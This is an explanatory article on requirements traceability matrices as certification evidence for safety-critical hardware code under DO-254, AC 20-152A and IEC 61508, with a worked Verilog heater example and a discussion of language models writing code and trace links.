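# Requirements traceability matrices as certification evidence for hardware code written by language models

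## Traceability matrices and the standards that govern hardware code

A requirements traceability matrix records which requirement each piece of a design implements and which test checks it. Developers of aircraft computers, plant shutdown systems and other safety-critical electronics keep one because nobody can establish that such equipment is safe enough just by running it. Authorities and assessors therefore judge the equipment largely by how the developers built it, and they use the matrix to trace a requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to the test that checks it. The practice covers both ordinary software and hardware code, which is the text engineers use to describe digital circuits. Language models can now write hardware code and fill in the matrix.

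### From text to circuit

Engineers write hardware code in a hardware description language (HDL), usually Verilog or VHDL. Most of it is at register-transfer level (RTL), which means that the text sets out what each register in the circuit holds and how its value changes at each tick of a clock. Here is a small block of Verilog for an imaginary device that stops a turbine when it spins too fast:

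```verilog
// REQ-12: overspeed shutdown
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)
    shutdown <= 1'b0;
  else if (speed > SPEED_LIMIT)
    shutdown <= 1'b1;
```

At each tick, the block switches the shutdown signal off if someone is resetting the device. Otherwise, it switches the signal on if the speed is over the limit. These lines describe a circuit that works at the same time as every other block on the chip, whereas a processor would run the lines of a program one after another.

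Part 4 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's functional safety standard, describes how tools turn HDL text into a device (IEC, 2010). A synthesis tool turns the HDL into a gate-level netlist, a list of simple logic elements (AND gates, OR gates, flip-flops, latches) and the connections between them. Layout tools then place those elements and route the wires. For an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a factory makes the chip from the finished layout. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a standard part, and the developer loads a configuration that sets what each of its blocks does and how the blocks connect. Programmable logic devices (PLDs) are simpler parts that developers also program.

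A mistake in hardware code is expensive to fix once the device is in service. An ASIC has to be replaced with a new chip because the mistake is in the silicon. Some FPGAs can be programmed only once, so they also have to be replaced. The IEC adds that manufacturers cannot fully test these one-time programmable FPGAs during production because of the nature of the programmable element. A re-programmable FPGA can take a new configuration, but the tools produce a new netlist with new timing, so the developer has to verify the device again before the change is loaded onto units in the field.

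### Requirements, links and the matrix

A requirement is a numbered statement of something the device must do or a limit it must stay within, specific enough to check. For example, REQ-12 for the turbine device might be: "The device shall switch on the shutdown output within 2 milliseconds of the speed passing 10,500 revolutions per minute, and shall hold it on until reset."

A trace link is a recorded claim that one item implements, refines or tests another. The comment at the top of the Verilog block is a simple trace link, recording the claim that the block implements REQ-12. Another link would connect REQ-12 to a simulation that takes the speed past the limit and monitors the output. The matrix is the full set of such links between requirements, design, code and tests. The developer keeps it as a controlled record, with versions and a change history.

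Engineers follow the links in both directions. Forward tracing runs from REQ-12 to the code and tests, and exposes a requirement that no code implements. Backward tracing runs from a block of code or a test to the requirement that justifies it, and exposes circuitry that no requirement calls for, such as a debugging port that someone forgot to remove. Unimplemented requirements and unrequested circuitry are both orphans. A false link, where the code does not do what the linked requirement specifies, is harder to spot because both of its ends exist. If an engineer edited the block above so that the shutdown signal turned off again as soon as the speed fell, the REQ-12 comment and the matrix would stay the same.

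Engineers call a requirement derived when it comes from a design decision and has no parent requirement. In the example, the speed signal arrives out of step with the chip's clock, so a careful designer passes it through two registers in a row before using it. No turbine-level requirement mentions this. The derived requirement has to go to the people who do the safety analysis, who have never seen it and may care that the two registers use up a little of the 2 milliseconds.

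The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular AC 20-152A, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), treats a requirement as derived if it does not trace to a higher-level requirement. A requirement that only splits or restates a higher-level one in hardware terms still traces to it, so it is not derived. The FAA notes that derived requirements often specify the expected behaviour under abnormal and boundary conditions. It wants applicants to validate every requirement of the device, derived or not, by confirming that each is correct and that the set is complete.

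### Levels of rigour

How much of this a developer must do depends on what happens if the device fails. Aviation grades this by design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The FAA's circular covers hardware that contributes to functions at DAL A, B or C, though only a limited set of objectives applies at C. Its use is optional at DAL D.

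IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. By the standard's definition, which the OPC Foundation reproduces in its online reference, a SIL applies to a safety function, so the common phrase "a SIL 3 chip" is incorrect. A supplier can properly use "SIL 3" only to mean that a system is capable of supporting safety functions up to that level.

IEC's failure targets also help to explain why certification relies so heavily on paper records. In Part 2 of the standard, IEC (2010) puts the lower limit on the failure target for a continuously operating function at one dangerous failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long to test on one device. Developers can estimate how often parts wear out or break at random. But an error in hardware code is in every copy of the device from the first day, and IEC concedes that nobody can in general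 put a probability on such systematic failures. It lets a developer claim the target for a safety function if the work has met all the requirements in the standard. Evidence about the development process therefore takes the place of a measurement, and the traceability matrix is part of that evidence.

### Which standard applies

Which standard applies to a piece of code depends on what the code is turned into. People confuse the standards mainly because Verilog looks like software. Engineers write it in text files, keep it under version control, and compile it. IEC's definition of software, an "intellectual creation comprising the programs, procedures, data, rules" and documentation of a data processing system, does not obviously exclude Verilog either.

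| What the developer writes | Civil aviation | IEC 61508 (edition 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A program that runs on a processor | DO-178C, with AC 20-115D and AMC 20-115D | Part 3 |
| Hardware code for an FPGA, PLD or ASIC | DO-254, with AC 20-152A and AMC 20-152A | Part 2 |
| Scale of rigour | DAL A to E | SIL 1 to 4 |

DO-178C is the standard for airborne software. RTCA, the US body that publishes it, dates the original to 1981 and the current version to 2011 in *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issues the equivalent text as ED-12C. The FAA recognises the standard in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, does so in the matching *AMC 20-115D* (2017).

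Airborne hardware code falls under DO-254, which RTCA issued in April 2000 and EUROCAE publishes as ED-80. Because DO-254 is old and vague in places, the FAA and EASA jointly wrote a supplement with extra objectives for custom devices, which include PLDs, FPGAs and ASICs. The FAA published it as AC 20-152A, and EASA as *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020). The supplement adds detail where DO-254 has little, including on the review of links between HDL and requirements at DAL A and B.

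A device can require much less documentation if it is simple, meaning that tests and analyses can cover its behaviour completely under all foreseeable conditions. The FAA considers factors such as the number of functions, clocks and state machines, and whether the state machines depend on one another. It also warns that an item built entirely from simple items may be complex. Any device that does not qualify as simple is complex, and DO-254 applies to it with the whole supplement.

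IEC 61508 covers software in Part 3 and the rest of the electronic system in Part 2. IEC's use of "ASIC" includes FPGAs and PLDs, and Part 2 has a table of design measures specifically for user-programmable devices, so Verilog for an FPGA belongs to Part 2. If that FPGA contains a small processor, the Verilog that describes the processor is still hardware code, but the program running on it is software and belongs to Part 3. Aviation makes the same division, with DO-254 for hardware and DO-178C for software.

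None of these documents is law. The FAA says that its circular has no legal force and is "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance with the airworthiness regulations. An applicant who chooses to use the circular is expected to follow it in every applicable respect, unless the FAA has accepted a deviation. EASA will also consider an alternative, provided that it ensures an equivalent level of safety and that EASA approves it for the product in question. An applicant may therefore propose an unusual method, such as using a language model to write trace links, but must justify it. The natural place to do so is the Plan for Hardware Aspects of Certification, in which the applicant sets out how it intends to satisfy each objective. If the authority agrees that a piece of evidence satisfies an objective, the applicant receives certification credit for it.

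IEC describes its publications, including IEC 61508, as recommendations and leaves it to independent certification bodies to attest conformity. The consultancy Gofore (2025) names the TÜVs, a family of inspection companies, as typical assessors. Committees in particular industries also base their own standards on IEC 61508, so its rules reach many projects that never cite it directly.

DO-178C does not govern hardware code, but hardware teams borrow its tracing scheme, which is the most explicit of the three. The scheme links system requirements down to source code and across to test results, in both directions. It can be adapted to hardware because the processes are close enough; IEC notes "significant similarities between the ASIC and the software design processes". Authorities also draw on DO-178C. EASA, for example, allows applicants to use it and its companion DO-330 when they qualify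 a hardware design tool. A team that models its matrix on DO-178C still has to satisfy the objectives of DO-254.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508, from April 2010, is still in force, but a third is close. IEC circulated the committee draft of Part 2 for a vote between February and May 2025, then registered the final drafts of Part 2 on 29 May 2026 and Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting on both closed on 13 November 2026, and no notice of publication had appeared by early December. In a conference abstract, exida, a functional safety company, gave the planned publication date as late 2026 or early 2027. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027. The scope statements already use the designation "IEC 61508-2:2026", so a citation in that form does not prove that the edition has been published.

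For hardware code, the largest change is a new Part 2-1 on semiconductors. It takes over the design measures for ASICs and FPGAs, along with the V-model, a diagram that pairs each step of a chip's design with its verification step. Exida counts about 27 pages on semiconductors in edition 2, spread across seven parts, and more than 100 in the new part. The ASIC and FPGA tables in edition 2 are in an annex that IEC labels informative, but Part 2-1 is normative, so a developer who claims conformity will have to meet it. BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment a proposal (65A/1065/NP) to issue the material early as a technical specification, because the committee worried that events would overtake the standard before 2027.

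IEC (2026) also lists a clarification of the traceability requirements in Annex B among the significant changes to Part 2. In Part 3, IEC (2026) moves the traceability requirements from the individual development phases into a single table of activities that run through the whole software life cycle. Part 3 also adds an annex of new requirements for off-line tools, which engineers use during development. A team starting a long project now would do well to agree in writing with its assessor on which edition the matrix has to satisfy.

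### Who writes the code and who writes the links

DO-254, DO-178C and edition 2 of IEC 61508 all predate language models that can write usable Verilog. When they were written, people could reasonably assume that an engineer who understood the requirement wrote the code, and that an engineer recorded the link between the two. A model can now do either job, and the evidence in the matrix depends on which one it does. We assume throughout that nobody has verified the model itself.

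When a model writes the code, engineers write the traceability links. Before recording that a block implements REQ-12, an engineer has to read the block and decide whether it does. This gives the model's work a second review, in which the engineer may notice that the shutdown signal drops out when the speed falls. The quality of that review is limited by the engineer's patience with unfamiliar code, and an engineer who trusts the comment at the top of the block has checked very little.

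*Engineers write the code and a model writes the links.* The model may link a block to the wrong requirement or miss a link, but these mistakes affect only the traceability record, not the circuit. The designers who know what each block is for are still available and can correct the links if asked. A team with finished code and no matrix is usually in this position and has to infer the links afterward, which engineers call link recovery.

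Suppose a language model writes both the code and its trace links, and it misses the words "until reset" in REQ-12. It writes a block that lets the turbine restart by itself, then records that the block implements REQ-12. The link is correct under the model's reading of the requirement. Forward and backward tracing both succeed, although no engineer has yet compared the requirement with the code.

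## Building the matrix for a hardware design

Developers fill in the matrix from left to right as a project advances, starting with the requirements, then the code that implements them, then the tests and their results. In its handbook for software engineers, NASA recommends creating the matrix at the beginning of a project and putting one team member in charge of it, since managing the links takes a lot of work. A small project can use a spreadsheet, but somebody has to update it by hand each time a requirement or the code changes.

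In this invented example, an FPGA stops an electric heater from overheating a tank of liquid. A sensor sends the FPGA the temperature once a second, in whole degrees Celsius, and raises a separate fault line when it detects that it has broken. The system engineers have allocated two requirements to the FPGA. SYS-7 requires the FPGA to cut the heater's power after three samples at or above 120 °C and keep it off until an operator resets the device. SYS-8 requires it to keep the heater off whenever the FPGA is in reset or the sensor has failed.

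### Giving each requirement an identifier

SYS-7 contains two demands, and a device could meet one and fail the other. The FPGA team therefore splits it into separate requirements, each with its own identifier so that it can have its own code, test and result. In the table, a "trip" is the decision to shut the heater down.

| Identifier | Requirement | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| OT-1 | The device shall trip when three consecutive samples are at or above 120 °C. | SYS-7 |
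| OT-2 | After a trip, the device shall hold the heater off until reset. | SYS-7 |
| OT-3 | The device shall hold the heater off during reset. | SYS-8 |
| OT-4 | The device shall treat a sensor fault as a trip. | SYS-8 |
| OT-D1 | The device shall pass the sensor's fault signal through two registers in series before using it. | None (derived) |

*DO-254 Explained*, a white paper from the chip design tool vendor Cadence, advises writing down, naming and reviewing every requirement before anyone writes RTL. The 61508 Association (2023) publishes a template that assessors use with Part 3 of IEC 61508. They use it to check that each software safety requirement has a unique identifier and traces to the relevant system requirements. If the team adds or changes a requirement after fixing a baseline (an agreed reference version), the new text also has to trace to a change request.

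### Refining the requirements

The word "consecutive" appears in OT-1 but not in SYS-7. Read literally, SYS-7 would require the heater to shut down after three hot samples, even if they were spread over a year. Somebody has to choose between the interpretations, and it is better to do so while writing the requirement than while writing the code. A language model given only SYS-7 would have to pick one, and it might not mention the choice.

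Under DO-178C, the software team turns the system requirements allocated to it into high-level requirements, and those into low-level requirements. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) quote the standard's definition of a low-level requirement as one from which source code "can be directly implemented without further information". Splitting a function into smaller functions also produces a software architecture, which developers do not trace back to the high-level requirements because it is a design decision.

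The links go into an item named trace data, which section 11.21 of DO-178C defines.

| Link | Part of 11.21 | Objective that checks it | Software levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement to high-level requirement | a | A-3.6 | A to D |
| High-level to low-level requirement | b | A-4.6 | A to C |
| Low-level requirement to source code | c | A-5.5 | A to C |
| Requirement to test case | d | A-7.3 (high-level), A-7.4 (low-level) | A to D (high-level), A to C (low-level) |
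| Test case to test procedure | e | Part of the testing evidence | A to D |
| Test procedure to test result | f | Part of the testing evidence | A to D |

At level D, a developer can therefore trace system requirements to high-level requirements and then to tests without linking any source code. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) rewrites DO-178C as a structured argument for NASA and the FAA. Its level D argument likewise goes directly from the high-level requirements to the executable program. The low-level requirements and the architecture are added at level C.

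DO-254 has no low-level requirements. Hardware engineers go from requirements to a conceptual design, a high-level description such as a block diagram, and then to a detailed design. According to the FAA, the detailed design includes the HDL, timing constraints, pin assignments and the description of the interface to any software. A hardware team that borrows DO-178C's chain has to decide whether it needs a second tier of requirements between the first tier and the Verilog. One tier is enough for the heater because OT-1 to OT-4 are precise enough to code from. A device with several data buses and a few hundred requirements would need more than one tier, because an engineer would have to make many more decisions to get from "the device shall arbitrate between the buses" to code.

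### Recording derived requirements

OT-D1 requires the same pair of registers as in the turbine device, because the sensor's fault line can change at any moment, including when the FPGA's clock ticks. A register that samples a changing signal can briefly stay between 0 and 1, and different parts of the circuit might then read it differently. A second register gives the first one a full tick to settle. Someone writing SYS-8 would not have thought of this, so OT-D1 has no parent. The matrix has to record it as derived, because a blank cell could also mean that someone forgot the link.

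Like any derived requirement, OT-D1 then goes to the safety analysts. At DAL A and B, the FAA also wants someone independent to validate all five requirements.

At those two levels, the applicant should also write requirements that define abnormal and boundary conditions and what the device should do in them. The heater example is missing such a requirement. If an operator resets the device while the tank is still at 130 °C, the count of hot samples restarts from zero and the heater comes back on until three more samples arrive, which takes about three seconds at one sample a second. None of the five requirements forbids this. Tracing cannot reveal the omission because the matrix contains only requirements that someone has written, so reviewers have to find it during validation.

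*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such a gap. The team developed collision-avoidance software for drones at level B and modelled the high-level requirements in Alloy, a formal specification language. The Alloy tool found a scenario in which the software could identify a threat without starting a manoeuvre to avoid it. One requirement did not state when a manoeuvre should begin, and another did not state which threat took priority if there were several. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements.

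Zrelli and colleagues then linked the two derived requirements to system requirements in their matrix. A hardware team should be careful about copying this, since the FAA does not count a requirement with a higher-level parent as derived. A link to the nearest system requirement may be useful as a cross-reference, but the derived requirement should stay on the list that goes to the safety analysts.

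### Dividing the code into blocks

Here is the complete Verilog for the heater, in six labelled blocks:

```verilog
module overtemp (
  input        clk,
  input        reset,
  input        new_sample,  // high for one tick per sample
  input  [7:0] temp,        // degrees Celsius
  input        fault_in,    // from sensor, not aligned with clk
  input        debug_en,    // from a pin on the board
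  output       heater_on
);
  reg        fault_a, fault_b, tripped;
  reg  [1:0] hot_count;
  wire       trip_now, heater_ok;

  // B1: synchroniser
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    fault_a <= fault_in;
    fault_b <= fault_a;
  end

  // B2: count of consecutive hot samples
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)
      hot_count <= 2'd0;
    else if (new_sample) begin
      if (temp < 8'd120)
        hot_count <= 2'd0;
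      else if (hot_count < 2'd3)
        hot_count <= hot_count + 2'd1;
    end

  // B3: decision to trip
  assign trip_now = (hot_count == 2'd3) | fault_b;

  // B4: memory of the trip
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)
      tripped <= 1'b0;
    else if (trip_now)
      tripped <= 1'b1;

  // B5: safe output
  assign heater_ok = ~reset & ~tripped;

  // B6: debug override
  assign heater_on = heater_ok | debug_en;
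endmodule
```

An `always` block describes registers that update at each clock tick. An `assign` statement describes logic whose output continuously follows its inputs. In Verilog, `|` means "or", `&` means "and" and `~` means "not".

The team has to decide how much code each link should cover. In AC 20-152A, the FAA asks for traceability between the requirements and the detailed design but does not fix a unit. Cadence suggests tracing each requirement to the top-level RTL module that implements it, and leaves the method to the team. Tracing to modules takes little work, and the heater needs only five links, all to `overtemp`. But if a module has at least one valid requirement, all the code inside it looks justified, including code that nobody asked for.

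Linking single lines, by contrast, is too fine-grained. The six blocks contain 21 lines, and several, such as `end`, have no meaning on their own. If the matrix identifies lines by number, adding a line near the top of the file also makes every later link point to the wrong line.

For most designs, a sensible unit is the `always` block or `assign` statement, with a permanent label such as B4. It is small enough for an engineer to read and compare with a requirement. Even so, a single line can serve two requirements, as B5 does with `~reset` for OT-3 and `~tripped` for OT-2. If someone deleted `~reset`, the link from OT-3 to B5 would still look valid. Where a line controls something dangerous, the team can split it into two statements and link them separately.

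### Linking the code to the requirements

Section 10.4.1 of DO-254 lists what hardware traceability data should include. Aldec's *What is the DO-254 guidance regarding requirements traceability?* reproduces the list, which comes down to four correlations and an analysis:

1. system requirements allocated to hardware, with the hardware requirements;
2. hardware requirements, with the detailed design data;
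3. detailed design data, with the hardware item as built;
4. requirements (including derived ones) and detailed design data, with the verification procedures and results;
5. the results of a traceability analysis.

The heater's Verilog enters at the second correlation. AC 20-152A then adds objectives that bear on the links, or on the evidence at either end of them:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | DAL |
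|---|---|---|
| CD-3 | Validate every requirement, with independence at A and B | A to C |
| CD-4 | Review the links between the detailed design and the requirements | A and B |
| CD-5 | Review the reports from the synthesis and layout tools | A to C |
| CD-6 | Review each test against the requirements it traces to | A to C |
| CD-8 | Define abnormal and boundary conditions as requirements | A and B |
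| CD-9 | Set criteria for HDL code coverage, if using it for elemental analysis | A and B |

At DAL C, CD-4 requires only that the detailed design satisfy the hardware design standards, which include the coding standards. The FAA's *Simple and Complex Electronic Hardware Approval Guidance* (2017) required applicants at levels A and B to trace from the requirements through the conceptual design, detailed design and implementation to the results. At levels C and D, it required only the links from requirements to tests. The FAA has since cancelled that order and dropped the chapter containing these rules from its replacement, to avoid duplication or conflict with the newer circulars. But the rule for levels C and D came from a note in DO-254 itself, so a DAL C project can still cite that note to support a matrix that links requirements to tests and has no column for code.

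An engineer can record a link as a comment in the code, which Aravantinos and Diehl describe as the typical form, or as an entry in the matrix. A comment stays with the code when someone moves that code to another file. But if the team keeps links in both places, the two sets will sooner or later differ, so the team has to decide which is the master copy. In the heater code, the comments hold only block labels, and the matrix holds the links.

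The team also needs a rule for what counts as a link. A useful rule is to link a block only to the requirements that explain why it exists. Linking each block to every requirement that depends on it would connect nearly every block here to nearly every requirement, because all the blocks help control the same heater. Under the narrower rule, B2 links to OT-1 because it counts hot samples, and B3 links to OT-1 and OT-4 because it determines whether to trip. B4 links to OT-2 because it stores the trip, and B5 links to OT-2 and OT-3 because it turns the heater off. B1 links to OT-D1. These seven links are not one-to-one, and they do not need to be. NASA notes that one requirement can trace to several design elements and one element to several requirements.

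Under this rule, the matrix leaves out dependencies through shared signals. For example, if an edit stopped B4 from ever setting `tripped`, no trip would reach the heater and the device would fail OT-1, OT-2 and OT-4, but the matrix lists B4 only under OT-2. Rerunning only the OT-2 test would catch this mistake but could miss a subtler one, such as an edit that made B4 ignore sensor faults. When the design changes, the team therefore also needs a list of which blocks read and write each signal, which simulation and synthesis tools can generate.

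Concurrency causes a related problem. In a program, an engineer can often trace a requirement through the function calls, but all six blocks of the heater code run at the same time. If the operator presses reset in the same tick as the third hot sample arrives, B2 and B4 both reset, and the sample is lost. No single block contains that behaviour, which concerns both OT-1 and OT-3. *Guideline for Design and Safety Validation of Safety-Critical Functions* (Söderberg, Hérard and Mortensen, 2005) compares writing HDL to drawing a circuit diagram and warns that most methods for validating hardware or software must be modified before they work for HDL.

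In its cancelled order, the FAA said that concurrency occurs wherever independent streams of data interact, for example through shared resources, arbiters or several state machines. For simple devices at DAL A and B, it wanted applicants to test all possible concurrency conditions, which is feasible for the heater. For larger designs, a practical substitute is to give an important interaction its own requirement (such as "reset shall take priority over a trip"), with its own matrix row and test.

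### The same links under IEC 61508

IEC approaches traceability through tables of recommended techniques. Edition 2 of Part 3 has traceability entries for nearly every phase of the software life cycle:

| Phase | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | System safety requirements to software safety requirements | Safety requirements to the perceived safety needs |
| Architecture | Software safety requirements to architecture | Architecture to software safety requirements |
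| Detailed design | Software safety requirements to design | No entry |
| Module and integration testing | Design specification to test specifications | No entry |
| Hardware and software integration | Design requirements for integration to integration test specifications | No entry |
| Validation | Software safety requirements to validation plan | Validation plan to software safety requirements |
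| Modification | Software safety requirements to modification plan | Modification plan to software safety requirements |
| Verification | Design specification to verification plan | Verification plan to design specification |
| Functional safety assessment | Assessment requirements to assessment plan | No entry |

Every entry is recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. A highly recommended technique is not compulsory, but a developer who leaves it out should record why. None of the entries lists source code as one end of a link. A developer could therefore follow them all with links that stop at the design documents, and those links would not show an override added during coding.

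The SIL also affects how rigorous the tracing should be. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) reproduces an informal scale from the standard. At SIL 1 and 2, the evidence for a technique may have limited objective acceptance criteria or none. At SIL 3, it should have objective criteria wherever these are available, with reasons for any exceptions. For a matrix, a suitable criterion might be that every safety requirement is linked to at least one block and one passing test, and every block is linked to at least one requirement.

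Strictly, none of this applies to Verilog for an FPGA, which Part 2 covers. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* describes Part 2's separate lists of design measures for digital ASICs and programmable devices, with each measure recommended or highly recommended depending on the SIL. Examples in Stiemke's *Safety Integrity Level Compliant Programmable System Design* (2012) include coding guidelines, code inspection, functional simulation and timing analysis. By Stiemke's count, a quarter of the measures require something "proven in use", such as a simulator or synthesis tool.

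An FPGA team can use Part 3's traceability entries to fill in the detail, if its assessor agrees. Söderberg and colleagues set a precedent when they wrote a guideline for HDL under the first edition and cross-referenced it to Parts 1, 2 and 3.

Edition 3 will make the borrowing simpler because IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) gathers Part 3's traceability requirements into one table. A team working to edition 2 can prepare by keeping one matrix for the whole project, with a column for each phase, instead of writing a separate trace document at the end of each phase.

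### Linking tests and results

The heater team writes four simulations and one analysis:

- T1 sends two samples at 120 °C, one at 119 °C and then three at 120 °C. The heater must go off only after the last one.
- T2 trips the device, lets the temperature fall to 20 °C, and checks that the heater stays off until reset.
- T3 holds the device in reset while the tank is cool, and checks that the heater is off.
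- T4 raises the fault line while the tank is cool, and checks that the heater goes off.
- A1 is an inspection of the netlist and the layout, to confirm that both registers of the synchroniser are there and close together.

OT-D1 gets an analysis because ordinary RTL simulation treats a register as either 0 or 1, never as a value in between, so T4 would pass even if B1 had only one register. The FAA recommends physical tests in the device's operating environment, but it accepts that some requirements need other methods, such as simulating the post-layout netlist. The applicant should justify each of these cases.

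Under CD-6, a reviewer confirms that each test suits the requirements it traces to and that the tests cover those requirements completely. This is necessary because if T1 used samples at 150 °C, it would still be linked to OT-1 and pass, but it would miss the common mistake of tripping above 120 °C and not at exactly 120 °C.

Cadence suggests that each test write the expected result, the actual result and the verdict to a log file, which the matrix can then reference. The matrix should also record which revision of the code the test ran on, since a pass on revision 14 doesn't show that revision 15 would pass.

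### The finished matrix and the debug override

The forward matrix for revision 14 looks like this:

| System requirement | Device requirement | Code | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-7 | OT-1 | B2, B3 | T1 | Pass |
| SYS-7 | OT-2 | B4, B5 | T2 | Pass |
| SYS-8 | OT-3 | B5 | T3 | Pass |
| SYS-8 | OT-4 | B3 | T4 | Pass |
| None (derived, sent to safety analysis) | OT-D1 | B1 | A1 | Pass |

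Every requirement has code, a test and a passing result, but anyone who sets the `debug_en` pin high can switch the heater on at any temperature, after a trip or even during reset. The simulations missed this because they all kept `debug_en` low, as a test writer working from the requirements naturally would.

For the backward trace, an engineer lists the blocks in the source file and looks up each one:

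| Code | Device requirement | System requirement |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | OT-D1 | None (derived) |
| B2 | OT-1 | SYS-7 |
| B3 | OT-1, OT-4 | SYS-7, SYS-8 |
| B4 | OT-2 | SYS-7 |
| B5 | OT-2, OT-3 | SYS-7, SYS-8 |
| B6 | **None** | **None** |

B6 is an orphan. The list of blocks has to come from the code itself, because the forward matrix contains only B1 to B5, and sorting it by its code column would not reveal B6. For the same reason, a DAL C matrix that links only requirements to tests would not expose the override.

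Code coverage might have caught it too, depending on the criteria. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) suggests several, including that the tests reach every statement and exercise every condition in a statement. Every simulation reaches the `assign` in B6, so the heater code scores 100% for statement coverage. Only condition coverage reveals that `debug_en` was never high. The applicant would then have to analyse and justify the uncovered condition. The FAA also warns that coverage does not measure whether the requirements-based tests are complete.

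NASA advises the project team and the assurance staff to discuss orphan design elements. If an element turns out to be necessary, they add the missing requirement. If nobody needs the override here, the simplest fix is to connect `heater_on` directly to `heater_ok` and remove the pin. If the technicians need it for commissioning, its requirement has no parent, so the requirement is derived and goes to the safety analysts. They would probably insist on a way to disable the override in service.

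Linking B6 to an existing requirement is the wrong fix. An engineer in a hurry could link it to OT-3, arguing that B6 drives the heater and OT-3 is about the heater. This would complete the backward trace but leave the override in place.

Purchased HDL blocks also add unrequested functions, because they often include features the project does not use. The FAA suggests writing derived requirements to control or deactivate these features. The team can then trace the code that switches them off to those requirements and test that it meets them.

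### From the code to the device

DO-254's third correlation links the detailed design to the hardware as built. The team cannot make this link block by block, because the synthesis tool does not preserve the blocks. An FPGA performs most of its logic in lookup tables, each of which can compute any function of a few inputs. B5 and B6 have three inputs between them (`reset`, `tripped` and `debug_en`), so a tool would most likely put both into one lookup table. No part of the finished chip would then correspond to B6 alone. If the designer of the surrounding code tied `debug_en` permanently to 0, the tool would remove the override. B6 would still be an orphan in the source, and the override could return if someone reconnected `debug_en`.

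Tools can also duplicate registers, merge equivalent ones or move logic across registers. The team should therefore add a constraint that requires the tools to keep both registers in B1 and place them near each other. The constraint is part of the detailed design, so it needs a link to OT-D1, as B1 does.

Applicants make the third correlation indirectly. They review the tool reports under CD-5 to confirm that synthesis and layout ran properly. They simulate the post-layout netlist, which the FAA describes as the closest virtual representation of the physical device, and test the device itself. Configuration records link the tested device to a particular version of the source.

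Software developers have a similar problem with compilers. According to LDRA, a vendor of verification tools, DO-178C lets them measure structural coverage on the source code. But at level A, they need additional verification if the compiler generates object code that does not trace directly to source statements.

### Putting everything under configuration control

A link is meaningful only between particular versions of two items, so the team puts the requirements, code, tests, results and matrix under configuration control together. For software, The 61508 Association wants safety analyses, requirements, design documents, source modules, test plans, results and tools under configuration control. It also wants records of document and code reviews included, though it acknowledges that the standard does not explicitly require them.

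DO-254 has two control categories, HC1 and HC2, and HC1 is the stricter. Cadence describes a typical progression in which engineers work freely at first, use revision control once the initial design is done, and add bug tracking after the code freeze. The FAA wants the detailed design data, which includes the Verilog, under HC1 at DAL A, B and C.

The applicant also writes a hardware configuration index, which identifies what the device consists of. The FAA's list of contents includes the part number, the programming file, every source file, constraint and script with its version, the test bench, and the instructions for building and loading the programming file. A companion index covers the environment, including the design and verification tools. If a language model wrote the Verilog, its name and version would logically go there too, though a hosted model may no longer be available when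 someone needs to repeat the work.

Suppose that, a year later, the customer wants the heater to trip at 115 °C. The team raises a change request and issues a new version of OT-1. Its forward links lead to B2, B3 and T1, and an engineer marks these links as suspect until someone rechecks them. B2 needs a new threshold and T1 needs new temperatures, while B3 stays as it is.

This changes only one row of the matrix, but it can change much more of the FPGA. Stiemke shows that after an edit to one HDL block, the tools may place the unchanged blocks differently on the chip. The heater team would have to repeat the timing analysis for the whole device. They would also have to repeat A1, because the two registers of the synchroniser may no longer be next to each other.

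## How certification authorities and assessors audit the matrix

A large project can have thousands of trace links, so auditors check a sample. In aviation, the authority or someone acting for it reviews the project at several points and follows selected links from end to end. Under IEC 61508, an assessor works through a list of checks, some of which also call for a sample. The conclusions an auditor can draw from an error-free sample depend on how they picked it and how errors are distributed across the matrix.

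### The four aviation reviews

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) describes four reviews of a software project, which engineers call stages of involvement (SOIs). The FAA's hardware order used to refer to the same four reviews.

| Review | When it takes place | Main data the reviewers need | Links they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOI #1, planning | Most plans and standards are complete | Plans, standards, any tool qualification plans | None yet, only the plan for making them |
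| SOI #2, development | Typically at least half of the requirements, design and code is complete and reviewed | Requirements, design, source code, problem reports | Between requirements, and from requirements to code |
| SOI #3, verification | Typically at least half of the verification and test data is complete and reviewed | Test cases, procedures and results, the test baseline | From requirements to tests and results |
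| SOI #4, final | The final build and all verification are complete | Configuration index, accomplishment summary, remaining problem reports | All links, for the version going into service |

An applicant who wants a language model to write code or links should raise it at SOI #1. By SOI #2, half of the code exists, and a disagreement about the method could mean redoing it.

The FAA has since removed the four stages from its orders. Its *Airborne Electronic Hardware Approval Guidelines* (2024), Order 8110.105B, leaves the number and scope of the reviews to each project. In *Mistake 3* and other posts about DO-254, Reeve attributes the change to industry pressure for more flexibility. Reeve is a designated engineering representative (DER), an engineer whom the FAA authorises to review projects on its behalf. Engineers still use the stages. For example, Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022) describes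 SOI #3 as the verification review. Reeve advises applicants to agree on the reviews early and put the schedule in the Plan for Hardware Aspects of Certification.

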